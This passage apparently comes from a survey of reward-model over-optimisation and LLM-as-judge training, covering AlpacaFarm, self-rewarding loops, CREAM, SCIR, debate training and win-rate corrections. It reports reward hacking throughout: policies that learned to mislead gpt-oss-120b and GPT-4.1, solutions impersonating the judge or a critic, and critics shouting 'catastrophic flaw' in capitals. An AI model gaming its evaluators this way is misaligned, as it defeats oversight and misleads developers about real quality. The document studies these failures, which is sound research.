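*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) set the pattern for later studies. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of answers in place of people. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels, optimised policies against the proxies by reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, and scored the results with the gold model. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one.

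The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Here $a$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $b$ sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = a/(2b)$, where the gain is $a^2/(4b)$. Halving $b$ therefore doubles both the distance to the peak and the gain there.

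Plain noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, the gold score rises half as much as the proxy's and never declines. A decline requires other kinds of error, such as errors that grow as answers become more unusual. In these runs, a drift penalty worked like stopping early and did not raise the gold score that a policy could reach at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

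More labels give a better proxy, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gold score rose roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. If the peak gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, 500 times as many labels would raise it by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy, and left tests with human preferences to future work.

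### A simulated arm and a human arm

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) contains the fullest check of a simulation against people. The researchers ran several training methods twice. In the simulated arm, OpenAI's models labelled the training pairs and judged the results. In the human arm, crowdworkers did both. Every policy began as a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on 10,000 example answers. The judges compared each policy's answers to 805 instructions with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

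The simulated arm used 13 annotators, each a different combination of model and prompt. Five ran on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003. One prompt asked the annotator to prefer long answers, and another asked it to prefer short ones. To imitate human inconsistency, the researchers reversed 25% of the training labels at random. They did not reverse labels when judging, because uniform noise does not change the order of the policies.

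For the human arm, the researchers hired the 16 crowdworkers who had agreed with them on more than 70% of the questions in a qualification test. They later dropped one worker whose labels matched GPT-4's only about half the time, which may have made the human arm slightly more like the simulated one. The human training labels cost $3,000, about 50 times as much as the simulated ones.

| System | Win rate, simulated arm | Win rate, human arm |
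|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| DPO | 46.8% | not tested |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (fine-tuning on best-of-$n$ answers) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples (the starting policy) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME (fine-tuning on preferred answers) | 36.6% | 37.9% |
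| Davinci001 | 24.4% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA 7B without fine-tuning | 11.3% | 6.5% |

The two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.98. Part of this agreement is easy to achieve, since almost any judge can tell GPT-4 from a LLaMA model that has not been fine-tuned. Among the six systems that the researchers trained themselves, the correlation is 0.94. Two of those six are plain fine-tuned models that are identical in both arms, so only four methods learned from preference labels in both. These four ranked in the same order in both arms, which would happen by chance one time in 24. DPO tied with PPO in the simulation, but nobody retrained it on the human labels, so the check does not cover it.

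The win rates match less well. The simulated annotators rated GPT-4 and ChatGPT about 9 points higher than people did, and the starting policy almost 8 points lower. Dubois and colleagues found that simulated annotators prefer answers from their own model. Such a preference would raise the scores of GPT-4 and ChatGPT and lower the score of any policy compared with Davinci003, the model behind four of the annotators. This preference cannot fully explain the differences, because the simulation also overrated the LLaMA model without fine-tuning.

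Improvements over the starting policy also match more closely between the simulated and human arms for some methods than for others. PPO gained 10 points in the simulated arm and 11 in the human arm. Expert iteration gained 5 points in simulation but only 1 with people, and Binary FeedME showed no change in simulation but lost 6 points with people. Each of these changes has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the individual mismatches could be noise.

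The two arms may agree partly because both people and simulated annotators tended to prefer longer answers. People chose the longer answer 62% of the time and the simulated annotators 64%. Training made answers longer in both arms, and best-of-16 sampling increased their average length from 278 characters to 570.

### The same policy before both judges

The PPO row in the table compares two policies, one trained on simulated labels and one on human labels, so it doesn't show whether a simulated judge scores a given policy correctly. To check this, Dubois and colleagues asked people to judge the PPO policy trained on simulated labels. They also trained a policy on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, without reversals.

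| Policy | Simulated judge | People |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 36.7% | 44% |
| PPO, labels from the 13 annotators with reversals | 46.8% | 43% |
| PPO, labels from one GPT-4 prompt | not given | 50% |
| PPO, human labels | not given | 55% |

Training on simulated labels improved the policy by 10 points according to the judge that shared the labeller's preferences, but people saw no improvement. If the two figures for this policy refer to the same training step, as they seem to, the evaluator bias rose from about −8 points to +4. This shift is more than three standard errors, treating the four win rates as independent. We would expect such a shift from the cheerful-offer example, and here human verdicts confirm it.

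The reversed labels do not explain the shift, because they would have made the policy worse under both judges, whereas it showed a clear gain under only one. Length is unlikely to be the main cause either, as both judges favoured longer answers about equally. Choosing the training step with the best simulated score may have added a little to the shift.

The correct ranking of methods therefore helps only a developer who then collects human labels. PPO was the best method in both arms, but a developer who released the PPO policy from the simulated arm would have gained nothing from the training.

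### Why one accurate annotator was misleading

The simulation needed its 13 annotators and reversed labels because a single GPT-4 prompt did not reproduce the over-optimisation seen with people. That prompt agreed with the majority of three people about 65% of the time, almost as often as another person did (66%). But when it supplied both the training labels and the evaluation, win rates kept rising however strongly the researchers optimised, and best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO. When people did both jobs, win rates peaked and then fell, and PPO was better. A researcher who relied on the single prompt would have trained for too long and chosen the wrong method.

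GPT-4 differed from people in its consistency, which Dubois and colleagues measured by how often one annotation departed from the majority of repeated annotations of the same pair:

| Annotator | Departures from its own majority |
|---|---|
| One GPT-4 prompt | 10% |
| 13 simulated annotators | 26% |
| People | 35% |
| 13 simulated annotators, with reversals | 43% |

GPT-4's choices were consistent, so a reward model could learn them closely, including the ones that people would not make. The proxy error stayed small, and the evaluator bias stayed hidden because GPT-4 was also the judge. Human labels are harder to learn from, so a reward model trained on 10,000 of them makes more errors of its own. Strong optimisation finds answers that exploit those errors, and people reject those answers.

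Reversing 25% of labels halves the average preference they express, so training a reward model to the same precision on closely matched pairs takes about four times as many labels. The researchers tried several rates and chose 25% because it was the lowest that produced over-optimisation, so the simulator's resemblance to people in this respect is partly a result of tuning. Without the reversals, the 13 annotators did not produce over-optimisation, although they were nearly as inconsistent as people.

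Settings did not carry over between human and simulated labels. The researchers settled on a PPO drift penalty ($\beta$) of 0.02 for human labels and 0.002 for simulated ones, partly because the reward models' scores had different scales. A simulation that ranks methods correctly may still be a poor guide for choosing $\beta$.

### gpt-oss-120b as labeller and final judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied much stronger optimisation, using gpt-oss-120b in place of people. The model scored answers on a scale from 0 to 9, producing about 164,000 training examples for smaller judges based on Qwen3. These judges then supplied the rewards for training three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts. The study included no comparison with human annotators.

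Some of the small judges gave a score directly, while others reasoned in writing first. Most of the reasoning judges were trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, then trained further with reinforcement learning. The table shows how well several of the judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test set (100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and what happened to the policies they trained.

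| Small judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's scores late in policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given written criteria | 89.7 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, without imitation | 85.1 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, without imitation | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, with imitation | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, with imitation | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

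Judges without reasoning led to over-optimisation at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The policies earned close to the maximum score from the judge that trained them, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b dropped. Larger judges delayed the drop, and a drift penalty did not prevent it. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found a similar pattern on school mathematics, where training judges accepted more and more answers without a clear gain in accuracy, and larger judges from the same family were fooled less.

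Judges' accuracy on the fixed test set did not predict which ones would produce highly rated policies. The 14B judge without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b more often than the 4B reasoning judge did, but only the 4B reasoning judge produced policies that gpt-oss-120b rated highly. The two 4B judges in the table differed by less than one point in agreement, yet their policies ended up at opposite extremes.

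Reasoning judges trained by imitation solved the problem only by the standard of the simulation. Liu and colleagues inspected roughly 100 outputs from a high-scoring policy and found that it had learned to mislead gpt-oss-120b instead of answering well, and that it did so in every one. The judge's original instructions already warned against such attempts, and several revised versions did not stop them either.

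The outputs also misled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy a score of 89.6%, just above DeepSeek-R1 and not far below OpenAI's o3. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the benchmark's difficult prompts. The policies based on Qwen scored much lower. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, and Liu and colleagues did not repeat the benchmark with a judge from another company, so it is unclear how widely other judges share this weakness.

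Imitation may explain how this happened. A small judge that has learned gpt-oss-120b's way of reasoning probably has many of the same weaknesses, so an output that misleads the small judge also misleads the original. In terms of the earlier formula, imitation reduced the proxy error, and optimisation then increased the evaluator bias. The simulation could detect only the proxy error, so people had to read the outputs to find the bias.

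### Rankings, gains and stronger optimisation

A high rank correlation for one set of annotators does not guarantee the same for another. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compares five judges' verdicts on nine systems with human votes. Of the 36 possible pairs of systems, two judges put 2 in the wrong order, two put 6, and one put 15. Two inexpensive models agreed with people more closely than two larger ones from Anthropic, so choosing the most capable model would not have given the best ranking. All five results were also compatible with purely random errors, because a ranking of nine systems contains too little information to reveal a systematic bias, and AlpacaFarm's correlation of 0.94 is based on only six systems.

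A judge that ranks methods correctly may still get the size of an improvement wrong. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) gives a small example from another field. A model judge and a human rater scored 20 pairs of programs and ranked the ways of producing the code similarly, with a correlation of 0.77, but the gap in the judge's scores was 2.8 times as large as in the human's.

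The choice of judge can even determine whether training appears to improve a model or make it worse. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to meet written criteria for medical and scientific answers, then had three frontier models check the results. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the scores it gave rose sharply, but the frontier models' scores soon levelled off. By the end of training, the three models unanimously rejected 65% of the medical criteria for which GPT-4o-mini had newly given credit, up from 39% at the start. With gpt-oss-120b as the training judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%, and the two sets of scores rose together. Yet judges shown the answers without the criteria preferred the model from before training. The trained policy covered more of the listed points but was less accurate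 and less concise.

AlpacaFarm's ranking also comes from fairly light optimisation. Its PPO policies peaked after 40 to 80 steps of 512 answers each, or about 20,000 to 40,000 answers. In the gpt-oss-120b study, the sharp rise in scores began after 700 to 1,000 steps of at least 1,024 answers each, or more than 700,000 in total. The policies in the newer study also started out more capable. Dubois and colleagues list as a limitation that their simulator needs an annotator much stronger than the policy. Self-rewarding models do not meet this condition because they judge their own answers. Even a much stronger annotator is not enough, however, since gpt-oss-120b was much stronger than the Llama policy that misled it.

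The usual protection against over-optimisation is to keep the checkpoint that a trusted judge scores highest. This works in AlpacaFarm, where the simulated judge's win rates fall once training has gone too far. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the same rule would have selected a policy that had learned to mislead the judge, gpt-oss-120b, because that policy received the highest scores.

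## Repeated training: models that learn from their own verdicts

In most of the experiments so far, the labeller stayed fixed while the policy changed. In self-rewarding training, one model writes and labels the answers, and the updated model does both in the next round. A mistaken preference can therefore change the labeller as well as the policy.

### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, introduced the method with Llama 2 70B. They first fine-tuned the model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer out of five. Each round then had four steps:

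1. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts.
2. The current policy wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The same policy graded each answer three times, and the researchers averaged the grades.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest grades formed a preference pair, and DPO on these pairs produced the next policy.

Training ran for two rounds, with 3,964 pairs in the first and 6,942 in the second. GPT-4 judged the policy's answers against those of GPT-4 Turbo.

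| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with human rankings when grading | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |

GPT-4 did none of the labelling, so the doubled win rate reflects more than the policy's preference for its own answers. But the answers also more than doubled in length, the win rates are not adjusted for length, and accuracy on the two tests with answer keys fell slightly. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and they too found a growing advantage over the fine-tuned baseline. However, the sample was small, and people may share some of GPT-4's preference for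 longer answers.

The policy's skill as a grader came mostly from human judgements. Before any self-training, the researchers trained it on grading examples whose scores matched human rankings, which raised its agreement with those rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%. Self-training added 3 points. Claude 2, an outside model, also influenced the outcome by comparing successive checkpoints to decide when each round should stop.

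### How a small preference compounds

Suppose a model ends 55% of its answers with an offer of further help, and people are indifferent to the offer. Suppose also that the model's labels match its writing habits, so that when only one of two answers has the offer, it picks that answer 55% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model gives exactly this rate if an answer's reward is its log-probability.

At $\beta = 1$, one round of DPO multiplies the odds of including the offer by $55/45 = 1.22$, which raises its frequency to 60%. If the original model keeps labelling, every later round multiplies the odds by 1.22 again. If the updated policy takes over the labelling, it applies its new preference of 60%, so the next round multiplies the odds by 1.49, and the one after that by 2.23.

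| Round | Answers with the offer, original model labels | Answers with the offer, latest policy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 65% | 69% |
| 3 | 69% | 83% |
| 4 | 73% | 96% |

If the final self-labelled policy judged its own answers against the starting model's, its win rate would be 69%. With the starting model as judge, it would be 52%, and with people as judges, 50%. The first figure is higher because both factors in the bias have grown. The policy now uses the offer 41 percentage points more often than the starting model, and its preference for the offer as a judge is 46 points above indifference.

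The drift penalty gives little protection here, because each round measures drift from the latest policy. Even with a fixed labeller, four rounds at $\beta = 1$ have the same optimum as one round at $\beta = 0.25$. Yuan and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$, at which the first round alone would raise the offer's frequency from 55% to 90%.

### Overconfident labels in 7B models

Each label records only which answer scored higher, so it overstates a 55% preference. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) argues that this overconfidence causes self-rewarding to fail in small models. When two answers are about equally good, a tiny difference in score still decides the winner, and the policy learns the distinction as if it were real.

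They tested versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 with about 7 billion parameters. These models graded poorly when asked for a written score, so they ranked five answers to each prompt by $h(y)$ from the DPO loss, with the starting model as the reference policy. Chance agreement would be 50%, but the new policy and its predecessor put only 39% of pairs in the same order after the first round of plain self-rewarding, and 46% after the second.

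Implicit Preference Optimization (2025) also avoids written scores. It takes preference labels from the model's own likelihoods and then trains with DPO, not identity preference optimisation.

CREAM reduces the confidence of the labels. With $C$ for the share of pairs that the current and previous policies put in the same order, and $\ell(a,b)$ again for the DPO loss with $a$ preferred, it minimises

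$$C\,\ell(y_w, y_l) + (1-C)\,\ell(y_l, y_w)$$

For a single pair, this loss is lowest when the policy's implied preference for $y_w$ equals $C$. At $C = 0.8$, training moves the policy towards an 80% preference and no further, and at $C = 0.5$ the policy learns nothing from the pair. The margin is finite, as in identity preference optimisation, but here it depends on how stable the labels are.

The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks with answer keys, so no judge's taste affects it.

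| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 49.4% | 80.2% |
| Plain self-rewarding, 2 rounds | 40.1% | 80.7% |
| CREAM, 2 rounds | 50.5% | 83.4% |
| External reward model with help from answer keys, 2 rounds | 59.4% | 82.1% |
| Plain self-rewarding, 5 rounds | not tested | 68.6% |
| CREAM, 5 rounds | not tested | 82.7% |

Plain self-rewarding made Llama 2 much worse within two rounds and Llama 3 within five. CREAM prevented the damage, but it improved Llama 2 by only about 1 point, while external labels improved it by 10. Disagreement between two versions of a model can show that a label is unreliable, but it can't supply the right one. Part of CREAM's benefit came from weaker training. Giving the ordinary DPO loss a quarter of its usual weight brought Llama 3 to 81.3% after two rounds, which closed about a quarter of the gap between plain self-rewarding and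 CREAM.

Wang and colleagues report an average $C$ of 0.39 in CREAM's first round, which fits the explanation badly. If the code follows the printed formula, the reversed labels had 61% of the weight in that round, and the policy was learning to prefer the answers it had ranked lowest. The low value may be an artefact, because the first round compares a ranking by $\log \pi_1 - \log \pi_0$ with one by $\log \pi_0$, the term subtracted in the first ranking. Llama 3 gained 1.5 points in that round, compared with 0.7 from the labels as recorded. The direction of the labels seems to have mattered little at that stage.

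### Disagreement inside one model

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compared a model's verdict when prompted as a judge with the DPO quantity $h(y)$ from the same model in the same round. For Mistral-7B under plain self-rewarding, the two gave different winners on 48–52% of pairs in every round. Guessing would produce the same rate of disagreement, and this model's prompted verdicts were right on only about half of the pairs tested from RewardBench.

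Their method, SCIR, adds a loss that pulls the two scores together and makes both more confident. It also runs DPO only on pairs where they agree. A version of GPT-4 then compared the trained policies with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, which reports a raw win rate and one adjusted for length. These are the results for Mistral-7B-Instruct:

| Round | Plain: raw / adjusted | Plain: characters | SCIR: raw / adjusted | SCIR: characters |
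|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16.1% / 23.5% | 1,549 | 17.6% / 22.1% | 1,576 |
| 1 | 26.1% / 26.7% | 1,916 | 29.8% / 28.8% | 2,122 |
| 2 | 27.2% / 24.8% | 2,446 | 34.2% / 34.8% | 2,004 |
| 3 | 28.4% / 24.0% | 2,871 | 35.9% / 35.0% | 2,161 |

After the first round of plain self-rewarding, the raw win rate kept rising while the length-adjusted win rate fell. A developer who saw only the raw win rate would have continued training, although the apparent gains came from longer answers.

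SCIR did much better on both measures, but it is unclear which part of the method was responsible. For the weaker Mistral-7B, the researchers repeated the last round with one component removed at a time. The full method raised the adjusted win rate from 18.5% to 24.9%, and every reduced version reached at least 22.4%. Agreement between the two scores can't reveal a preference they share. Both favoured long answers, so Zhou, Guo and colleagues added a separate length penalty.

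### Correcting length in DPO's implicit rewards

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, measured the length bias in the labels. They took two DPO-trained models, ranked new answers by $h(y)$, and paired the highest-ranked with the lowest-ranked. The highest-ranked answers were 1,031 characters longer on average. Training on such pairs makes the next round's answers longer.

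They corrected the score before choosing the pairs:

$$h_{\text{LR}}(y) = h(y) - \alpha\,|y|$$

Here $|y|$ is the answer's length, and a search finds the $\alpha$ that brings the average length difference between winners and losers closest to zero. At $\alpha = 0.023$ the difference fell from 1,031 characters to −21. The method needs no extra training runs, but it assumes that better answers are not longer on average than worse ones. It also corrects only the feature that the researchers chose to measure, so a preference for cheerful offers would remain.

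With this correction, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose by 8.0 points for Zephyr and 9.4 for a model based on Llama 3. In each round, the researchers also mixed in pairs from the original DPO training, so that the policy would not depend entirely on its own labels. Chen, Liu and colleagues describe these pairs as human preferences, but they come from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated the answers. A version of GPT-4 also judges the answers in AlpacaEval 2.0, so preference leakage may account for some of the gain.

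### An audit with a hidden answer key

A rising acceptance rate can mean that a policy's answers are better or only that they look better to the judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) distinguished these cases using an answer key hidden from both the policy and the judge. In each round, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics questions and judged whether each answer was correct. DPO then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. The policy had to answer in a fixed format with its reasoning mode off, which kept its accuracy low.

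On 1,319 test questions, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three training runs, while true accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

With $A$ for accuracy, $s$ for the share of right answers accepted and $f$ for the share of wrong answers accepted, the acceptance rate is

$$A\,s + (1-A)\,f$$

The judge already accepted about 96% of right answers at the start, so almost all of the increase came from $f$, which rose from 65% to 91% in one run. The formula also implies that the judge can overstate accuracy by at most $1-A$, which is small when the policy is accurate. When the policy could reason before answering, it was right 84% of the time, and the gap was 9 points out of a possible 16. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions, the policy was 89% accurate and there was no inflation.

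A further comparison showed that the answers had changed, whether or not the judge had too. On a sample of 128 questions, the original model, frozen as a judge, accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written after it. The accepted wrong answers from after training were shorter on average, so length cannot explain the increase. When Zhou used the answer key instead of the judge's verdicts as the training signal, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap stayed the same.

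Other judges accepted more wrong answers too. The last column below is the change in acceptance rate each judge would have reported, calculated from its error rates and the policy's accuracy of about 20%.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the labeller) | 65% | 91% | +20 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | +15 points |
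| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | +12 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | +5 points |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 44% | 55% | +7 points |

The true change was slightly negative, but judges from other companies would still have shown a gain, though a smaller one than the shared judge showed. Training against all three families at once made matters worse. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in that training, rose from 56% to 85%.

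The judge could have caught most of these errors. It still accepted 72% of the wrong answers when told to recompute the answer, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. A judge that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so $f$ cannot exceed its own error rate on those questions. Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the test questions when solving independently as the judge. When its independent solutions were used as the training signal, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs, though the policy's accuracy also stayed flat in these runs.

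Having a judge commit to a solution before giving a verdict works only when the judge can solve the task and a program can match the answer exactly. It therefore doesn't suit open-ended requests, which have no single answer. On programming problems, it helped judges with 8 billion parameters but made one with 1.7 billion slightly worse.

The main experiment is also an extreme case, because the same model could solve 93% of the questions as a judge but only about 20% as a policy in the restricted format. Real policies seldom have such a large handicap. With Gemma-3-12B as policy and judge, three of five training runs showed the inflation, with acceptance rates rising by 16 to 21 points. But the effect can appear without restricting the policy or training it. When Qwen3-1.7B picked the best of its own 16 solutions to programming problems, its acceptance rate exceeded the true success rate by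 59 points, compared with 20 points for a single solution. The success rate itself rose only from 27% to 29%.

### What the convergence theory guarantees

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that repeated self-rewarding converges. They define the reward for an answer as its log-probability under the current policy, the rule in the cheerful-offer example. If each round reaches its optimum exactly, then

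$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

Their main theorem concerns the share of prompts on which the final policy gives its own most likely answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. After $T$ rounds with $n$ pairs each, this share is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\;\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}\right)$$

The number $\kappa_0$ measures how unsure the starting model is, and equals the average, over prompts, of one divided by the probability of its most likely answer. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that any policy in the sequence gives to its most likely answer on any prompt, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between that answer and the second most likely one. Fu and colleagues stress that the $\kappa_0$ term shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and conclude that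 repeated training overcomes a poor starting model.

Their definitions weaken this conclusion. The minimum in $c$ includes the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$, and the second term in the bracket is never larger than the first. Running more rounds can therefore improve the bound by at most a factor of two. The first term is also large for long answers. If each token of a 100-token answer has probability 0.9, the whole answer has probability 0.000027, and getting $1/\sqrt{nc}$ below 0.1 requires about 4 million pairs per round.

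The theorem defines success as confidence, and no term in its bound depends on whether an answer is right. An exact update never changes which answer is most likely, so a wrong answer that starts at 55% probability becomes nearly certain, as the cheerful offer did. The update therefore amplifies any bias that affects the most likely answer, although Fu and colleagues describe the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases.

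A model's confidence can still be useful. If the right answer is the policy's most likely answer on 70% of questions, but sampling produces the right answer less than 70% of the time, sharpening moves accuracy towards 70%. Choosing the most likely token at each step can also miss the most likely complete answer when that answer has a probability below one half, and sharpening fixes this.

The theorem and Zhou's audit can therefore both be right. The theorem assumes that the set of trainable policies contains the optimum, that $c$ and $\gamma$ are above zero, and that the drift penalty is small. To conclude that the answers improve, one must also assume that the starting model's most likely answer is usually right, which is plausible for the audit's 84% accurate policy but implausible for its 20% accurate one. The audited policy also learned from a judge's verdicts on answers, while the theorem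 covers only rewards based on log-probabilities.

### A fixed judge on mathematics, with and without a critic

Keeping the judge fixed stops its preferences from drifting with the policy, but the policy can still learn to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) showed this with a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy and a smaller judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The policy solved competition-style mathematics problems, and the judge voted eight times on whether each final answer was correct. The reward was the share of favourable votes. The researchers used the answer key only to measure accuracy.

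The reward kept rising, but accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The simulations showed the same over-optimisation, but measured it against a gold model instead of an answer key.

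In the debate version, the same policy also played a critic that read each solution and argued that it was wrong. The judge saw both texts. If the solution's reward was $r$, the critic's was $1-r$.

| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. Accuracy then stayed near its peak, which was the larger benefit because a developer without an answer key can't see where the peak is and would probably train past it. Some of this stability may come from slower training, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only about half of each batch trained the solutions.

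The critic helped more when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its replies to 50 words. The policy then exploited the judge quickly without a critic and more slowly with one. Adding a rebuttal from the solver brought accuracy almost back to the level of the normal judge with a critic. The policy exploited the judge faster when the judge saw two solutions at once, as in preference labelling, than when it saw one, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness.

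The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in a blog post with the same title as the paper that its critiques used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. In early runs without a length limit, the critic won almost every debate and accuracy collapsed. A 150-word limit prevented this, but it may also have kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest testing the method on tasks without answer keys by using a stronger model as a stand-in for the truth. This would again raise the question of whether that model's preferences match people's.

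## Tests of corrections: human labels, adjusted judges and panels

A developer who trained a policy on a judge's labels can estimate how people would rate the policy without asking them about every answer. The developer can, for example, keep the same judge and correct the policy's measured win rate using human verdicts on a sample of the comparisons. Other remedies change the judge's instructions, alter the answers given to it, or replace it with a panel.

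### Subtracting the judge's average error

DDPO and DIPO use prediction-powered inference (PPI) during training. Applying it to a finished policy is simpler, because the answers no longer change while people label them. Suppose that the judge alone compares answers to $n$ prompts, while the judge and people both compare answers to another $m$. As before, $\hat{Z}$ is 1 if the judge prefers the policy's answer, and $Z$ is 1 if a person does. The PPI estimate of the human win rate is

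$$\hat{W}_{\text{PPI}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat{Z}_i - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(\hat{Z}_j - Z_j\big)$$

For example, suppose a judge gives a policy a win rate of 72% on 2,000 prompts. On 200 other prompts, the judge gives it 70% and human labellers give it 58%. The judge overstates the win rate by 12 points on those 200 prompts, so the corrected estimate is 72 − 12 = 60%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of this estimate. With $p$ for the judge's win rate, $W$ for the human one and $D$ for the share of comparisons on which the two disagree, it is

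$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{D - (p-W)^2}{m}$$

The second term comes from the judge's error, $\hat{Z}-Z$, whose average square is $D$, as it was for DDPO's correction.

If the judge and people disagree on 30% of comparisons, the standard error in the example is 3.9 points. The 200 human verdicts alone would give 3.5 points, so adding the judge's 2,000 verdicts makes the estimate worse. If they disagree on 15%, the standard error falls to 2.8 points. Adding the judge's verdicts helps only when the disagreement rate is below about 24%, and even good judges can exceed that. GPT-5.2 disagreed with Chatbot Arena's voters on about 32% of comparisons.

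### Weighting the judge

PPI++ avoids this loss by giving the judge a weight, $\lambda$:

$$\hat{W}(\lambda) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} Z_j + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat{Z}_i - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\hat{Z}_j\right)$$

As in the training losses, $\lambda = 1$ gives plain PPI, and any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. The weight with the lowest variance is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Z,\hat{Z})}{(1 + m/n)\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat{Z})}$$

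Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that with this weight the variance is never higher than with human labels alone. In the example, $\lambda^*$ is 0.36 at 30% disagreement, which gives an estimated win rate of 58.7%, and 0.69 at 15% disagreement, which gives 59.4%.

| Standard error of the win rate | 30% disagreement | 15% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
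| 200 human verdicts only | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |
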